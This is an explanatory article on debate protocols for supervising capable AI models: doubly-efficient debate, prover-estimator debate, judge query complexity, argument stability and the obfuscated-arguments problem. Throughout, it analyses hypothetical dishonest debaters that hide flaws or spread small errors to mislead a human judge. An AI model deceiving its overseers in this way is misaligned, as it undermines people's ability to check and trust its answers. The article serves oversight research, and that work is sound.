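Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted when the argument is short enough to search, or when it would take many errors to overturn it. They had no solution for other arguments, which they believed many important decisions depend on. Later protocols build on one or the other of these two cases.

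### Writing out every step

The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob could always find the false half of Alice's argument. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead required that an honest debater need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgments stay fixed however much computation the problem needs.

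One of their examples is a model that writes contracts. Suppose a contract has 1,000 sentences, and checking it means asking a person about each sentence and combining the answers. In a doubly-efficient debate, the check could work like this:

1. Alice writes out the whole check, including the answer she predicts the person would give about each sentence.
2. Bob goes through it and names one step that he thinks is wrong.
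3. The judge checks that step. If it is a predicted answer, a person reads that sentence and gives the real one.

The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question. The debaters can predict its answers, and the judge has to consult it only about the step in dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover the case where a person's answers vary randomly, and they checked the main theorem for that case in Lean.

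Obfuscation fails here because Alice has written out every step. Bob can find one flaw in 1,000 steps by checking them all, which takes about as much work as Alice did. The disadvantage is that Alice has to write every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a model that writes software, which would have to document every part of its program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

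Debaters may be unable to write out their entire arguments on the questions where people most need help. A model may reach an answer by a short route that people cannot follow, while the version they can follow is too long for any model to write. Barnes and Christiano also point out that if debaters can write out their entire arguments, a developer could use a model that imitates a human checker to look for flaws in them, instead of running an elaborate debate.

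### Thirteen bits for the judge

A judge may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s), from the transcript and the question, that a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. In 2026 they proved that this number is at most log₂(*s*) + 3.

Suppose each of Alice's 1,000 steps combines two earlier bits into a new one. Bob identifies the false step by its number, which takes ten bits because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge reads that number, the step's result and the two bits it used, for a total of 13 bits.

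Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that something similar works for every question that debate can decide efficiently in principle. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, or about 20 for a question a million bits long. Letting the judge choose bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

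These figures are a poor guide to how long a person would need, since checking a bit in a formal computation is much simpler than judging whether a sentence in a contract is fair. The larger problem is that only an ideal Bob can always name the false step. In an obfuscated argument, the judge could check that step quickly, but nobody can find it. The paper leaves open whether the judge's work stays this small when the debaters' abilities are limited.

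### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, lets Alice break down a long argument as she goes, without writing it all out. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find something wrong with his probabilities. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more Bob's probability favours her answer.
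2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The program draws true and false values for the subclaims at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would then hold. On average, Alice gains if his new figures disagree with his old one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction.
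5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of Bob's new figures.

The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so if Alice is honest and eventually shows that Bob is wrong, she gains more than she lost in earlier rounds.

Suppose Alice's claim is false. She splits it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob says the claim has no chance of being true, exactly one subclaim is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks one subclaim, which Bob has rated 90% likely to be true, and says 90% is too low. If a person judges that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average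 of zero. Bob has kept her from benefiting from obfuscation without having to find the flaw.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can do this with limited extra computation. The proof's bound on that computation grows eightfold with each additional subclaim per split, so the splits have to be small.

### Which arguments are stable

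Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob is dishonest. He can give the same figures, a 0% chance that the claim is true and a 90% chance for each subclaim. He is completely wrong about the claim, but only ten percentage points off on any subclaim Alice picks. If she splits that subclaim into ten more, he can spread his error again and be only one point off on each. An honest Alice would then earn hardly more than a dishonest one.

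The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of the overall answer. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the overall answer must change with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a small number.

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and 200 out of 300 did. To overturn the majority, Bob has to cast doubt on 50 of the 200. Even if he spreads the doubt evenly across all 200, he has to be wrong by 25 percentage points about each one, which is an obvious error for Alice to challenge. Here *ρ* is 4, and the argument is stable.

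If only 50 of 99 studies had found the drug effective, a single error would overturn the majority. Bob could spread his doubt over all 50 and be wrong by just two percentage points about each. Here *ρ* is 50. For a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, *ρ* is 1,000.

Alice needs to find only one stable way of making her case. If she can't, the protocol rejects her argument even if it is true, because it can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. The researchers argue that this is reasonable when the steps depend on imprecise human judgment. Mathematical proofs are fragile by nature, so the researchers suggest that debaters could write them in a form that a program like Lean can check, and use debate for less exact claims.

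A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of the paper's first version. Three other researchers found and corrected the error, and they are co-authors on the July 2026 version. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it suits training better than deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### Rejecting fragile arguments outright

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob first calculates how fragile her argument is (*ρ*), and she loses at once if *ρ* is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim in the same way until a person judges the last one.

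Bob can pick a subclaim at random, without any opinion about which ones are true. If Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers on a subject support her and in fact most do not, then at least a quarter of the papers she cites do not support her, and a random pick among them has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't.

Suppose each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the splitting goes three levels deep, and *ρ* is 4 at each level. Checking every subclaim at the third level would take 99³, or 970,299, human judgments. One debate takes a single judgment and, if Alice is lying, catches her with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. About 190 debates are enough to catch her at least once with a probability of 95%.

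Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask for human judgments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and each step rests on a separate human judgment. To be right 95% of the time, Bob and the judge would together need at least 900 judgments. Bob could make most of these himself if he can predict what people would say, but he can't skip them. A protocol could get past this limit only by using knowledge of how people reach their judgments, and the researchers doubt that this can be done for people as it can for a computer program.

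These guarantees also depend on the human judgments being right. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, formal work on debate treats human judgments as the definition of what is correct. If people make mistakes, each additional check is another chance for a true claim to be rejected. Suppose a person wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, and Alice fails if she loses any of the 190 debates. If the errors are independent, an honest Alice wins all 190 only 15% of the time. A developer could allow her a few losses, but would then need more debates to catch a dishonest Alice.

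Debate may be unnecessary when an argument is stable, meaning that its answer would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments behind it changed. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able models, at least one of which has a reason to tell the truth. They show that a single untrusted model can prove a stable answer to a judge. If the share is 1%, the judge has to consult people on the order of 100 times, however many judgments the full computation uses. They suggest making tasks stable by rewording questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But their method needs the whole computation specified in advance, while a debate lets Alice decide how to break down the problem as she goes.

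### When the model knows more than it can argue

All these protocols assume that Alice has an argument to break down. Irving lists this among the requirements of prover-estimator debate, along with stability. Alice must know how to answer every subclaim correctly. Barnes and Christiano doubted that very capable models' most important knowledge would take this form. They distinguished between knowing something through step-by-step reasoning and knowing it from patterns in a large amount of data. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer for good reasons and still be unable to write an argument a layperson could check step by step.

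The gap is likely to widen as models become more capable. If a model has concepts that people lack, an argument that people can follow may be structured completely differently from the model's own reasoning. The model might then be unable to find a flaw in that argument, even if it wrote the argument itself. Barnes and Christiano concluded that supervising such a model would require either a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or grounds for trusting what the model has learned from data without checking each answer by debate. The newer protocols provide one such class, stable arguments, but nobody knows how many important decisions can be argued that way.

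According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before*, a summary of an interview from August 2026, Irving thinks AI companies have plausible plans for keeping their systems safe, including having capable models help supervise their successors, but he sees little evidence that these plans will work for superintelligence.

Experiments have not yet shown how often obfuscation would occur in debates between trained models. The debates about hidden stories and faulty programs usually depended on a single quotation or failing input, which an honest debater could find. Irving thinks that experiments since the OpenAI debates have been too weak to detect the problem, so it is not reassuring that they haven't found it. He wants more debates with human participants, and sets of questions designed to provoke obfuscated arguments.
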